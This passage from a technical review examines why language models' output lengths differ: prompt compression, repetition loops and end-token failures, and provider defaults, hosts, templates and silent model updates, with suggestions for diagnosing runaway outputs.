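All seven methods lengthened the answers of both OpenAI models and shortened those of Claude. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the seven comparisons for each model use the same set of answers to the full prompts. If those answers happened to be slightly short or long, all seven differences would shift together. The average changes are also only about 2% in either direction, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them.

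Random deletion, the crudest method, lengthened the OpenAI models' answers most. This fits Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that these models add words to make up for lost information. For Claude, they suggest that compression trims answers that are long to begin with. Three models are too few to tell whether the direction of the change, longer or shorter, depends on the company or on the usual length of the answers.

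One of their examples shows that a shorter answer can still contain extra text caused by the damaged prompt. The question was whether a boy had caused a computer to crash by logging on at the same time as his sister. Claude's answer to the compressed prompt began with 39 words apologising for the incomplete text and saying it would try to piece the information together. It then retold the story and answered the question. The answer was still shorter than the one to the full prompt, at 193 words instead of 206, because it left out a six-point argument. GPT-3.5-turbo's answer grew from 56 words to 97. It didn't mention any problem with the text, and it added a reference to instructions from the children's mother, although she had given none.

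Unsupported statements increased much more than answer length did. On short questions, the share of answers with at least one unsupported statement rose from 18% with full prompts to 53% with random deletion, on average across the three models, while answers from the OpenAI models grew by only 4–6%. A model can therefore fill a gap with a confident guess of about the usual length, which monitoring output length alone would miss.

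### Light compression in newer models

*CAVEWOMAN* tested newer models with 11,465 questions from five datasets. Its lightest compression deletes articles, prepositions, conjunctions and a few other function words, which shortens the average question by about 22%. The table shows how average output length changed in the four commercial models. The paper doesn't list the average lengths, so the last column uses rough estimates based on its prices and changes in cost.

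| Model | Change in output tokens | Change in cost | Approximate expansion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.1 | −2.6% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | +18.0 | +15.4% | 1.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +9.9 | +3.1% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +12.9 | +5.1% | 1.07 |

GPT-5.4's figure includes hidden reasoning, so the model may have reasoned longer about a garbled question and then given an answer of the usual length.

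When the prompt lost information that GPT-4o needed, the model's output length hardly changed on average, but its accuracy fell from 90% to 74% on school mathematics and from 82% to 74% on yes/no questions. Accuracy is a less useful guide for the Claude models, because the program that extracted answers often failed on their replies to full prompts. On one dataset, it found an answer in fewer than 4% of Sonnet's replies.

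This level of compression mostly removes grammar and leaves the task recognisable. In a mathematics problem about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs, all the numbers survive. LLMLingua-2, the paper's example of a stronger method, deleted the number of eggs used for muffins, so no model could work out the income from the remaining words. It also tended to delete the letters that label multiple-choice options, and accuracy on a set of science questions fell to 6–7% in all three models tested. Losing one number can matter more than losing twenty articles, so the share of words removed is a poor measure of the information lost.

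### Did the output caps hide some of the expansion?

*CAVEWOMAN* used the same lower output cap for lightly compressed prompts (300 tokens instead of 400) on the commercial models as on the others. The paper describes the settings as identical for all eight models, and its results confirm this. At the strictest level, where the cap was 20 tokens, outputs averaged 19.8 tokens across all models. Each model answered the same number of questions, so none can have averaged less than about 18.

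The lower cap can only make the measured expansion too small. If a model would write 400 tokens or more in both conditions, its output is counted as 400 tokens with the full prompt and 300 with the compressed one. Each 1% of outputs like this lowers the measured average change by one token.

The paper reports how many outputs reached 300 tokens only for its other experiment, in which models received full questions and instructions to answer in clipped language. In that experiment, 7.3% of Claude Haiku 4.5's outputs reached the cap, compared with 0.9% of GPT-4o's. If 7.3% of Haiku's outputs to compressed questions would have run to at least 400 tokens, a constant cap would have raised its increase from 9.9 tokens to about 17. The true share could well be higher, because models in the compression test were instructed to give complete answers instead of clipped ones.

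The cap probably affected GPT-4o's near-zero change less, although the share of its responses that reached the cap in the compression test is also unknown. The gap between GPT-4o and Haiku may therefore be larger than reported.

### Do provider labels hold across model generations?

In *CAVEWOMAN*, both Claude models wrote more when prompts were compressed, and GPT-4o's output stayed the same length. The 2025 study had suggested a different pattern, with compression lengthening the answers of OpenAI's models and shortening those of Anthropic's. Claude Haiku went from a 2% decrease in its third generation to a 5% increase in version 4.5.

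This doesn't prove that the newer Haiku reacts differently. The 2025 study removed about half of most prompts and *CAVEWOMAN* removed about a fifth, using different methods. One counted words and the other counted tokens, and GSM8K is the only dataset they share. To find out whether the model changed, an experimenter would have to give both versions the same compressed prompts under the same cap.

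Results for GPT-4o-mini show how much such differences in method can matter. With half the prompt removed, its expansion ratio was 1.00 to 1.04 in the 2025 study but 1.26 to 1.52 in Johnson's. This is partly because the original answers were longer in the 2025 study, averaging 75 words, compared with 22 to 33 tokens in Johnson's. The studies may also have used different snapshots. Even so, the gap between the studies for this one named model is larger than the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic models within the 2025 study.

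*CAVEWOMAN* avoids most of these problems because it gave every model the same questions and caps. The two OpenAI models differed by 18 tokens and the two Claude models by only 3, with both Claude models falling between the OpenAI ones. Knowing that a model came from OpenAI would have been little help in predicting its reaction. The paper draws no conclusion about companies, since it tested only two models from each.

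Two of the model names may be wrong. The model called GPT-5.4 may be the older GPT-5, and the snapshot listed for Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the date on which Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5. If the snapshot entries are right and the names are wrong, the measured differences would still be real, but they would come from earlier models rather than from GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6.

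## Why some outputs run until they are cut off

A long answer ends when the model produces its end-of-sequence token, but a runaway output continues until it reaches the output cap, so the cap determines its length. In the earlier example of model A, five runaways among 100 outputs raised the average from 20 tokens to about 70, while the median stayed at 20. Those five outputs contain 73% of all tokens. With a cap of 30,000 tokens instead of 1,024, they would raise the average to about 1,500.

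This arithmetic also affects Johnson's second study. Johnson gives the share of outputs that reached the cap, so we can subtract those and work out how long the others were.

| Model and benchmark, r = 0.3 | Outputs at the cap | Expansion ratio, all outputs | Expansion ratio without those at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat, GSM8K | 45% | 11.4 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek-Chat, HumanEval | 8% | 5.2 | 2.1 |
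| Mistral-Large, GSM8K | 18% | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-Large, HumanEval | 4% | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, HumanEval | 0% | 1.7 | 1.7 |

On HumanEval, DeepSeek's outputs expanded more than Mistral-Large's overall, but less when counting only those that ended on their own. These figures are rough because of the conflicts in Johnson's table, and because excluding capped outputs also excludes any long answers that would have ended a little later.

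### Repetition that reinforces itself

The best-known kind of runaway output is a loop, in which a model keeps repeating the same passage. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) credit Holtzman and colleagues (2020) with drawing wide attention to such "neural text degeneration" at low temperatures. Later work linked these loops to repetition in the training text. They became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, then returned with reasoning models, whose training examples contain a lot of backtracking and restating.

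A loop is hard to leave because each repetition makes the next one more likely. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, gave eleven open models texts in which one passage already appeared up to 200 times and recorded the probability of every next token. If Q_j is the probability of completing repetition j, then

P(m more repetitions) = Q_1 × Q_2 × … × Q_m

After 200 repetitions, the median odds of continuing with the expected token ranged from about 400 to 1 in Llama 3.2 3B to about 66 million to 1 in Gemma 2 9B. If those odds held for every token, a ten-token sentence would repeat another 100 times in about 8% of runs at 400 to 1 and in nearly all runs at 66 million to 1.

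Top-p sampling, which many services use, can remove the small remaining chance of ending the repetition. It draws only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 90%, so once the repeated token alone has 90%, no other token can be chosen. With a 90% threshold, 71–100% of the passages, depending on the model, were impossible to leave throughout the last ten repetitions. When the program could draw from the whole vocabulary, no passage was impossible to leave.

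Chen and Wang also sent five models structured tasks, such as writing JSON or tables, at temperature 0.6 with a limit of 3,000 tokens. Out of 360 outputs per model, Phi-4-mini looped to the limit in 119, Qwen3-8B in 86, Qwen3-4B in 59, Llama-3.1-8B in 54 and Gemma-2-9B in one. Gemma hardly ever started a loop, even though it had the strongest tendency to continue one.

Changing only the decoding prevented many loops. A penalty called DRY, which makes a token less likely if it would continue repeating a passage that the model has already written, reduced the number of loops at the limit from 319 to 150. A version that also counts repetitions reduced it to zero. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a test of DRY on three models, found a 47% reduction in its own measure of loops. However, Chen and Wang found that DRY lowered accuracy on mathematics by 2.5 to 14.2 points, probably because derivations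 reuse the same expressions. If one provider applies such a penalty and another doesn't, their models could produce very different numbers of runaways even with the same tendency to repeat.

Users also encounter loops. In August 2025, PC Gamer reported that Google's Gemini had failed to fix a programming error and then written "I am a disgrace" 86 times. Google's Logan Kilpatrick confirmed an "infinite looping bug" but gave no cause. The 86 repetitions total only 344 words, so the output may well have ended before reaching any cap.

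### Reasoning models at low temperature

Pipis and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest. They collected 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 words or word pieces at least 20 times. The table shows the results at temperature 0, also called greedy decoding.

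| Model | Responses with a loop |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B / 7B / 32B | 76% / 49% / 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning / Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 43% / 45% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5B / 7B | 30% / 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Within each family, larger models looped less, but the smaller of the two OpenThinker3 models looped less than a DeepSeek model about 20 times its size. Both OpenThinker3 models are distilled from a larger model, QwQ-32B, meaning that their developers trained them on its outputs. Both looped more than QwQ-32B did. Loops became rarer in all nine models as the temperature rose, though the OpenThinker3 models still wrote longer responses than QwQ-32B.

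Pipis and colleagues explain this with the example of a student that cannot tell which of several next steps is right. Suppose the teacher moves forward 70% of the time and goes back to an earlier point 30% of the time. If five ways forward seem equally plausible to the student, it gives each 14%. Going back, at 30%, is then its most likely single step, so greedy decoding always chooses it. When they trained a small model on a path-finding task with these probabilities, it reached the goal in 5.5% of greedy runs, compared with 20% for guessing.

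Raising the temperature gets such a model out of the loop, but the model still hasn't learned the right step. In a variant of the task whose training paths also included wrong branches, the model at temperature 1 averaged 67 tokens, while a perfect learner would have needed 25.

Their test on a real problem also suggests that the looping comes from the model's weights. They cut off a response from OpenThinker3-1.5B just before its final loop and had the student and teacher each continue it five times with greedy decoding. The student looped all five times and the teacher never did. Since the text and decoding were the same, the difference must come from the model, although they tested only one problem this way.

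Some developers warn against low temperatures. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's advice to run its R1 model between 0.5 and 0.7 "to prevent endless repetitions or incoherent outputs", and Alibaba's advice not to use greedy decoding with Qwen3. In the paper's own test of a very small Qwen3 model, loops appeared only when reasoning was on. An experimenter who sets every model to temperature 0 for a fair comparison may therefore test some of them under conditions their developers advise against.

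### Conflicting evidence on size

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found no significant link between loops and model size or distillation. They used 700 tasks designed to provoke loops, such as calculating a square root to hundreds of digits. The open models ran at temperature 0.6 with a mild repetition penalty. Separating repeated digits from repeated sentences explains much of the disagreement with Pipis and colleagues:

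| Family and sizes | Loops of digits | Loops of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B / 14B / 32B | 17% / 19% / 14% | 45% / 37% / 36% |
| Qwen3, 8B / 14B / 32B | 19% / 22% / 26% | 10% / 5% / 4% |

Larger models in both families produced fewer sentence loops, as on the AIME problems. In Qwen3, however, digit loops became more common with size, so the overall looping rate stayed at around 30%. The evidence on distillation is mixed. A version of Qwen3-8B distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 15% of cases, about half as often as Qwen3-8B.

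With reasoning off and default settings, six commercial models looped on 7% (Claude Opus 4.1) to 21% (Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash) of these tasks. Turning reasoning on, or switching to the provider's reasoning version, changed each rate by at most four percentage points.

Duan and colleagues observed that models often return to the same few ideas in new wording before they start repeating sentences word for word. Many sentences at this stage began with "Wait" or "But". A monitor of the models' internal states gave advance warning of 64–76% of sentence loops, but also raised false alarms on 24–34% of normal outputs.

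### When the end token fails

A model can also run on because it gives the end token too little probability. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) cites work by Yue and colleagues (2024) on models that describe images. Models trained on long captions often kept writing after they had described everything in the picture, partly because the end token had become less likely.

*QAM* (2026) provides more direct evidence that the cause can lie in the weights. The paper compares two ways of merging saved versions of a model into one. With one method, the merged model often failed to finish its answers to school mathematics problems. In one example, it wrote the same line 28 times until it reached the 256-token limit. As the researchers shifted the weights step by step towards those from the other method, the model repeated itself less often and its output length returned to normal.

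Training on incomplete texts may have a similar effect. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model retrained to write bytes instead of tokens. At temperature 0, half of its runaways were exact loops, and in the other half the model kept reconsidering the answer with almost no repeated text. The paper's explanation is that no training passage ended with an end marker that the model had to predict, so it never learned to close a very long line of reasoning. Reinforcement learning could worsen such a problem if it penalises long wrong answers only lightly, as the original GRPO does.

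Safeguards that force an output to end don't correct the answer. With three different safeguards, the retrained model still got only 120 of 198 questions right, compared with 170 for the original.

The host's software can cause a runaway even if the model ends its answer correctly. If the software is set to wait for a different end token from the one the model produces, generation continues past the answer, often with an invented user question and a reply to it. Correcting the setting should solve this without changing the weights.

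Software bugs can also disrupt the choice of tokens. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes a day of nonsensical answers to code that gave wrong results on certain hardware. OpenAI didn't describe those answers as runaways, but a bug that disrupts the choice of tokens could presumably also affect when the model picks the end token.

### How to diagnose a runaway

The last few hundred tokens usually narrow down the cause, and a second run under changed conditions can test it.

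| Likely cause | How the output ends | What to try | Where the cause lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | New, relevant material | Raise the cap | Neither; the cap is too low |
| Exact loop | The same lines or digits | Raise the temperature or add a repetition penalty | Weights, often made worse by decoding |
| Endless rechecking | New wording, same doubts | Raise the cap, then look for repeated ideas | Weights |
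| Weak end token | Complete answer, then padding | Run another version of the model | Weights |
| Wrong template or stop setting | Complete answer, then an invented turn | Correct the setting or use another host | Service |

The measured rate of looping depends on the threshold for repetition. When Pipis and colleagues relaxed theirs from 20 appearances of a 30-item sequence to 10 appearances of a 10-item sequence, QwQ-32B's loop rate rose from 4% to 49%. Nearly all the additional cases they inspected were harmless, such as a formula that the model had used several times. But their stricter threshold can miss loops in short outputs. A 60-token passage fits only 17 times in an output capped at 1,024 tokens, so it could fill the whole output without counting as a loop. Chen and Wang's rule suits short outputs better because it requires only that a passage of at least four tokens appear five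 times in a row and that the repetitions cover at least 60 tokens in total. Neither rule detects a model that keeps rechecking its answer in different words.

Raising the cap separates long answers from outputs that run on. If most outputs reach 1,024 tokens but few reach 8,192, they were long answers. If nearly as many reach the higher cap, they probably weren't going to end soon. Rerunning the prompt on another host with the same weights and temperature tests for a fault in the service, although hosts can differ in other ways. With open weights, an experimenter can calculate the end token's probability at the point where the answer is complete. A high probability suggests that the software ignored the token, and a low one suggests that the weights are the cause.

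### What is still unknown about the DeepSeek outputs

Johnson describes DeepSeek's responses to the shortened MBPP prompts as template code and explanations, which sounds more like a long guess than exact repetition. The results for halved MBPP prompts support this, because they show that DeepSeek can write much more than usual without reaching the cap. With those prompts, 88% of the outputs ended on their own, and by the calculation above, those averaged about 200 tokens, 11 times the length of the answers to full prompts.

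Duan and colleagues also found no loops from DeepSeek-Chat on 230 ordinary test questions, and only four sentence-level loops in their 700 difficult tasks. But those prompts were complete, and the model ran at its default settings and may have been a different snapshot. Zhang and colleagues' paper on verbosity compensation cites Ivgi and colleagues (2024), who found that weaker models tend to repeat themselves when uncertain, while more advanced ones tend to make things up. This too makes an invented task more likely than a loop, though template code could become repetitive after a few hundred tokens.

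If the cut reduced nearly all 50 MBPP prompts to the same eight or nine words, the 56-fold increase may also come from only two different outputs, because the same fragment should produce nearly the same output each time at temperature 0. Prompts of 27 to 29 words keep eight words, and those of 30 or more keep nine. Johnson reports an average length of 30.1 words and a standard deviation of 0.96, so about 73% of the prompts would keep nine words if lengths are normally distributed.

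That 73% is close to the 74% of outputs that reached the cap. Perhaps the longer fragment produced one text that ran to 1,024 tokens, and the shorter one produced another that ended at about 1,010. This would explain why some outputs apparently ended just short of the cap, but not the impossible standard deviation. The match could also be a coincidence, since the 74% may come from the first study.

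Johnson published no transcripts, so we don't know whether the final tokens repeat, whether the outputs would have ended with a higher cap, or whether DeepSeek writes as much at other temperatures. Sending the two fragments again at several caps and temperatures would answer these questions for a current model. Answering them for the original model would require the same weights, which Johnson identifies only as DeepSeek-Chat with 671 billion parameters.

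## Service settings, hosts and silent updates

Anyone who reruns Johnson's shortened prompts on DeepSeek will test a different service as well as a different model. DeepSeek set 24 July 2026 as the end date for the name "deepseek-chat". According to DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, the current "deepseek-flash" uses reasoning unless the developer switches it off, and the temperature setting has no effect while reasoning is on. If an experimenter copied only Johnson's temperature of 0 and cap of 1,024 tokens, the service would ignore the temperature, and the outputs might consist entirely of reasoning.

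### Defaults and length controls

A default is the value a service uses when a request leaves out a setting. The table compares one model from each of three companies in late 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 preceded Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Models overview* now lists.

| | OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Sol | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | DeepSeek, deepseek-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning by default | On | On | On |
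| Can the developer switch it off? | No | No | Yes |
| Default effort | Medium | High | High |
| Other effort levels | Low, high, xhigh, max | Low, medium, xhigh, max | Low, max |
| Output cap | Optional | At most 128,000 tokens | 64K by default, 128K at max effort, 8K without reasoning; at most 384K |

Requesting medium effort from all three models would not give them the same setting, because DeepSeek accepts the word "medium" but runs the request at high effort. Even a level that every company offers doesn't fix the amount of reasoning. Anthropic's Korean prompting guide, *Claude Fable 5.1 프롬프팅*, warns that levels with the same name produce different amounts of thinking in different models, and it advises developers to retest effort levels when they move from Fable 5 to 5.1.

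Models from different providers are also hard to run at the same temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting from requests that use reasoning, which rules out setting it for GPT-6.1 Sol. The smaller GPT-6 Luna does allow requests without reasoning, so it can still be compared with deepseek-flash at temperature 0, with reasoning off in both. Google's 2025 guide to Gemini 3, the generation before its current Gemini 4, recommended leaving temperature at the default of 1.0 and warned that lower values could cause loops.

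DeepSeek restricts top-p sampling too. With reasoning on, it raises any threshold below 95% to 95% for deepseek-flash, and with reasoning off, deepseek-flash always samples from the whole vocabulary. Developers using deepseek-flash on DeepSeek's own service therefore can't set the 90% threshold at which Chen and Wang found many loops impossible to leave. They can set it for deepseek-v4-pro if they switch reasoning off.

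Output caps vary even more between services. NVIDIA, which hosts ByteDance's open model Seed-OSS-36B, stops its outputs at 2,048 tokens unless the request sets another limit. Tencent Cloud recommends caps of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens for general tasks with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. A runaway output would end after 2,048 tokens under NVIDIA's default and after 65,536 under DeepSeek's default with reasoning on, a 32-fold difference due to the services' settings rather than the models. OpenAI recommends that developers starting to work with its reasoning models reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and the answer, about 24 times the cap in Johnson's second study.

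OpenAI also offers a verbosity setting. For GPT-5 models, the levels are low, medium (the default) and high. OpenAI describes the setting as an influence on detail, not a hard limit, but doesn't explain in that description how it works. The forum thread *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API* began with a complaint that low verbosity had no effect on GPT-5.1 when reasoning was off. One user in the thread reports that the service adds a line to the prompt that states the desired "oververbosity" on a scale from 1 to 10. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. If the user is right, the verbosity setting is a length instruction that the developer never sees, and models may follow it about as unevenly as they follow other instructions.

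Published documentation doesn't cover every default. In *GPT-realtime model default reasoning*, the user nbo2 asked which reasoning effort level OpenAI's speech models use when a request doesn't specify one. The reply was "low", with a note that the reference for those models didn't mention it. Researchers don't need to know the defaults for the controls they set explicitly, so it helps to set every one available.

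### Text that the service adds or changes

A chat model takes a single continuous text as input. The service builds this text with a chat template, which puts special markers around each message and adds one to show where the model's answer begins. Two services with different templates can therefore give their models different inputs even when a developer sends both the same words.

Some services add their own instructions to the model's input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* links to the system prompt that the model uses on claude.ai and in the Claude apps. Answer lengths measured in the app reflect both the model and that prompt, so a developer who calls the model directly may see different lengths.

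A service may also edit what it receives. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, a test of hosts that run the company's Kimi K2 models, describes one such edit. Agents often make tool calls, which are structured requests to another program such as a search engine, and each call has an identifier. Moonshot's own service rewrites the identifiers of earlier calls into the form Kimi K2 expects before the model reads them. A host that skips this step gives the same weights slightly different text, which can lead the model to write faulty identifiers in new calls.

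Changes to the output affect length measurements more directly. If a developer asks DeepSeek for JSON and the model writes something else, the service replaces that text with spaces. A character count would include the spaces, and the response can still be labelled as having ended naturally. DeepSeek also offers an optional safety review of prompts and answers, and it counts the review's tokens as output tokens, so switching the review on would raise the measured length even if the answer stayed the same.

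Text added to a prompt, such as a template or system prompt, is easy to notice when the prompt itself is empty. Cutting a three-word prompt to 30% and rounding down leaves no words, and some of the nearly empty prompts of Borisov and colleagues are blank or contain only spaces. OpenAI's *Create a model response* lists the input text as optional. If a service accepts an empty message, the model still receives the template and any system prompt, and responds to those. If the service rejects the message, there is no output to measure, and the average leaves out the prompts with the least information.

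### The same weights on different hosts

With open-weight models, researchers can keep the weights constant and change only the service. Outputs still differ for several reasons, including numerical precision.

Quantisation rounds the weights, which slightly changes the score the model computes for every possible next token. The highest-scoring token usually stays the same. When the top two are nearly tied, however, rounding can reverse their order, and the outputs of the quantised and original models may differ from that token on.

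Rounding can also shift the score of the end-of-sequence token. Changing that score by d multiplies the odds of stopping by e^d. For a model with a 5% chance of stopping at each step, a shift of −0.1 lengthens the mean output from 20 tokens to about 22. Tripling the mean would take a shift of about −1.1 at every step, which is large for a rounding error. Quantisation could still lengthen outputs greatly if it pushed some of them into loops, because a single different token may be enough to start one.

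Small errors matter more in long outputs. If rounding changed one token in a thousand, about 98% of 20-token answers would be unchanged, but almost no 10,000-token answer would. A test with short answers could therefore miss a fault that affects nearly every long one.

The inference software, which runs the model, also introduces differences. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends on the software, the hardware and often the number of requests the machine processes together. Two identical requests at temperature 0 can therefore produce different texts, even on the same host.

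Template errors can do more damage because they change the input. A developer who ran Kimi K2 with vLLM, a widely used inference program, traced much of its poor performance on tool calls to the chat template. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends using copies of Kimi K2 released after two specific corrections to the template. Someone who downloaded the model before those corrections would have had a faulty template even though the weights were correct.

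Hosts also interpret the same settings differently. According to DeepSeek's model card for V3-0324, a snapshot from March 2025, the company's own service converted a requested temperature of 1.0 to 0.3. Another host running the same weights would normally apply 1.0. Vercel's gateway, which forwards requests to many hosts, translates effort levels according to the model and host, so "max" can become "xhigh". On the host Tinfoil, the open models Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 always reason, and they use maximum effort unless the developer chooses another level.

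DigitalOcean limits reasoning to a share of the output cap that depends on the effort setting. According to its *How to Use Reasoning with the Chat Completions and Responses API*, the share is 20% at low effort, 50% at medium, 80% at high and 95% at max. At high effort, raising the cap from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens therefore raises the reasoning limit from about 6,550 tokens to about 26,200. An experimenter who raised the cap to avoid truncated outputs would also let the model reason for longer, and might mistake the extra length for text that the lower cap had cut off.

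### Tests of hosts

If the official weights are available, a tester can check a host by comparing its outputs with reference outputs. Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They sent the same prompts repeatedly to 31 commercial services offering Llama models and tested statistically whether the answers could have come from the weights Meta had released. For 11 services, the answers differed too much to pass the test. The test doesn't identify the cause of a difference, which could be quantisation, a modified model or an unusual decoding setting.

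In the K2 Vendor Verifier, the reference is Moonshot's own service. Moonshot sends 4,000 requests to each host and records whether the model makes a tool call or answers in another way. It then computes a similarity score:

similarity = 2 × (requests on which both make a tool call) / (host's tool calls + Moonshot's tool calls)

In the round of November 2025, two of the 13 outside hosts and inference programs fell below Moonshot's threshold for the Kimi K2 Thinking model, and two of 14 did for the earlier K2 0905. Solving the formula for the number of shared calls shows how they differed:

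| Host and model | Host's tool calls | Moonshot's tool calls | Similarity | Shared calls (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes, K2 Thinking | 3,657 | 1,958 | 68% | 1,912 |
| NovitaAI, K2 Thinking | 1,778 | 1,958 | 72% | 1,349 |
| Groq, K2 0905 | 1,042 | 1,274 | 70% | 805 |
| Nebius, K2 0905 | 644 | 1,274 | 51% | 485 |

On Chutes, the model made a tool call on nearly every request where Moonshot's service did, and on about 1,700 others. On Nebius, it made only 38% of the calls in Moonshot's results. A tool call is often much shorter than a written answer, so differences this large would probably change average output length, but Moonshot did not publish output lengths.

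When Moonshot compared repeated runs on its own service, the average similarity was only 76% for K2 Thinking and 84% for K2 0905, because the model's output varies by chance. The thresholds are therefore 73% and 80%. NovitaAI's 72% is so close to the threshold that it is weak evidence of a fault, while Nebius's 51% is far outside the normal variation. The results are a year old, and hosts may have corrected their settings since.

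A newer version of the check covers more possible faults. Moonshot AI reports in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that wrong decoding settings caused a significant share of the odd benchmark scores users had reported. In response, it fixed temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 95% on its own service whenever the model reasons. Later tests of outside hosts still found widespread differences from the official service.

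The new version first tests whether a host enforces such settings and then runs five benchmarks. One uses problems from the AIME mathematics contest with a cap of 98,304 tokens, because long outputs reveal quantisation damage and errors in the model's stored record of earlier tokens. For this test, Moonshot lists only the accuracy of its own service, 98.4%. Every run already produces long outputs, so reporting their average length and the share that reached the cap would take almost no extra work and would provide the missing comparison of hosts.

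### Changes over time

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The researchers asked the models whether given numbers were prime and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's answers shrank from several hundred characters to about four, because the June version mostly left out the steps and answered only yes or no. GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions became longer. The researchers could compare the versions because OpenAI still offered both versions of each model.

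More recent changes are well documented, but their effect on output length has rarely been measured. DeepSeek's change log shows that even a name with a version number can refer to several models over time. "deepseek-v4-flash" referred to a preview version from April 2026 and to the official version from 31 July. After DeepSeek retired that model in September, the name temporarily pointed to V4.1 Flash. The official version had the same architecture and size as the preview, and DeepSeek had only repeated the later stages of training. If someone had recorded output lengths before and after 31 July, the comparison would have been good evidence of how much training alone can change them.

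In the log, DeepSeek discusses length only in general terms. It gives no figures for the shorter outputs of October 2026, and in May 2025 it warned only that its updated reasoning model might use more tokens on complex tasks. The log also helps identify which model Johnson tested. If Johnson sent the requests between 1 December 2025 and the release of the papers in March 2026, "deepseek-chat" referred to DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning.

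Other companies also offer model names that can switch to a newer model. OpenAI's "Chat Latest" points to the Instant model currently used in ChatGPT. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, as it stood in October 2025, describes short names that switch to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of its release. A month-long study that uses such a name may average results from two models, even though the name in its requests stays the same.

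A switch of this kind could change the behaviour that Johnson measured. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification instead of making assumptions, and that it tends to give detailed, formatted responses. A shortened prompt that once produced a long guess might therefore produce a one-line question, and complete prompts might produce longer answers than before. Both changes would lower the expansion ratio.

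Pinning a request to an exact snapshot prevents such switches. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* stated in October 2025 that snapshots with the same date are identical on all platforms. But some models have no dated name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the default snapshot as "gpt-6-astra", so the name wouldn't reveal a replacement.

Pinning a model version also doesn't stop the provider from changing much of the service, including default settings, templates, inference software and hidden instructions. DeepSeek's responses contain a "system fingerprint" that identifies the configuration behind the model, so an experimenter who stores it can at least see whether it changed during a test. Providers eventually retire snapshots, too. OpenAI announced shutdown dates in July and August 2026 for several model names from the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 generations, and Anthropic guarantees Claude Fable 5 only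 until June 2027, one year after its release.

Nobody seems to have tested thoroughly whether pinned models stay the same. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) quote OpenAI's promise that pinned models are stable and point out that evidence for it is lacking. They reviewed 85 papers from two software-engineering conferences held in 2024. Eighteen of these used OpenAI models and seemed to provide everything needed to repeat the work, but missing or broken material left only five complete enough to run. Two of the five were partly reproducible and three were not reproducible at all. These failures don't prove that the models had changed, because chance and undocumented details can also change results.

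### Tracing a threefold gap

Suppose model A writes three times as much as model B at default settings, counted in billed tokens. To find out why, an experimenter can remove one difference at a time and measure again. The numbers here are invented:

| Run | Model A | Model B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 1,800 tokens | 600 tokens | 3.0 |
| Reasoning off in both | 480 | 300 | 1.6 |
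| Same system prompt as well | 280 | 200 | 1.4 |
| Model A on a reference host as well | 240 | 200 | 1.2 |

The ratio falls by a factor of 1.9 in the first step, 1.14 in the second and 1.17 in the third, leaving a factor of 1.2. On the logarithmic scale used for Johnson's results, reasoning accounts for 57% of the gap, the system prompt for 12% and the host for 14%. The remaining 17% is due to the weights, if the reference host uses the official template and software and model B's host adds nothing of its own. If the ratio had stayed at 3.0 in every run, the weights would be the likely cause of the whole gap.

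These shares depend on the order of the steps. A system prompt that asks for brevity may also shorten the reasoning, and would then account for more of the gap if the experimenter changed it first. Testing all eight combinations of the three changes shows how much the effect of each depends on the others.

The effort setting also doesn't explain the whole 57%. How long a model reasons at a given effort level depends on its training, so switching reasoning off removes the effect of the setting and part of the effect of the weights. To separate the two, the experimenter can run both models at all their effort levels and compare output lengths at levels where they solve the same share of the tasks. If the gap disappears, the default levels probably caused it. If model A still uses three times as many tokens for the same accuracy, the way it was trained to reason is the better explanation.

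Some of these runs are impossible for models with closed weights. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 can't run without reasoning, so their lowest effort level has to be used instead. Outside researchers also can't run the weights on a reference host. However, Claude is available through Amazon's and Google's cloud services as well as Anthropic's own, and Anthropic promises identical snapshots on all of them. A difference in length between two platforms would therefore suggest that the service was responsible. Equal lengths would be less informative, because all the platforms might share the same template or hidden instructions.

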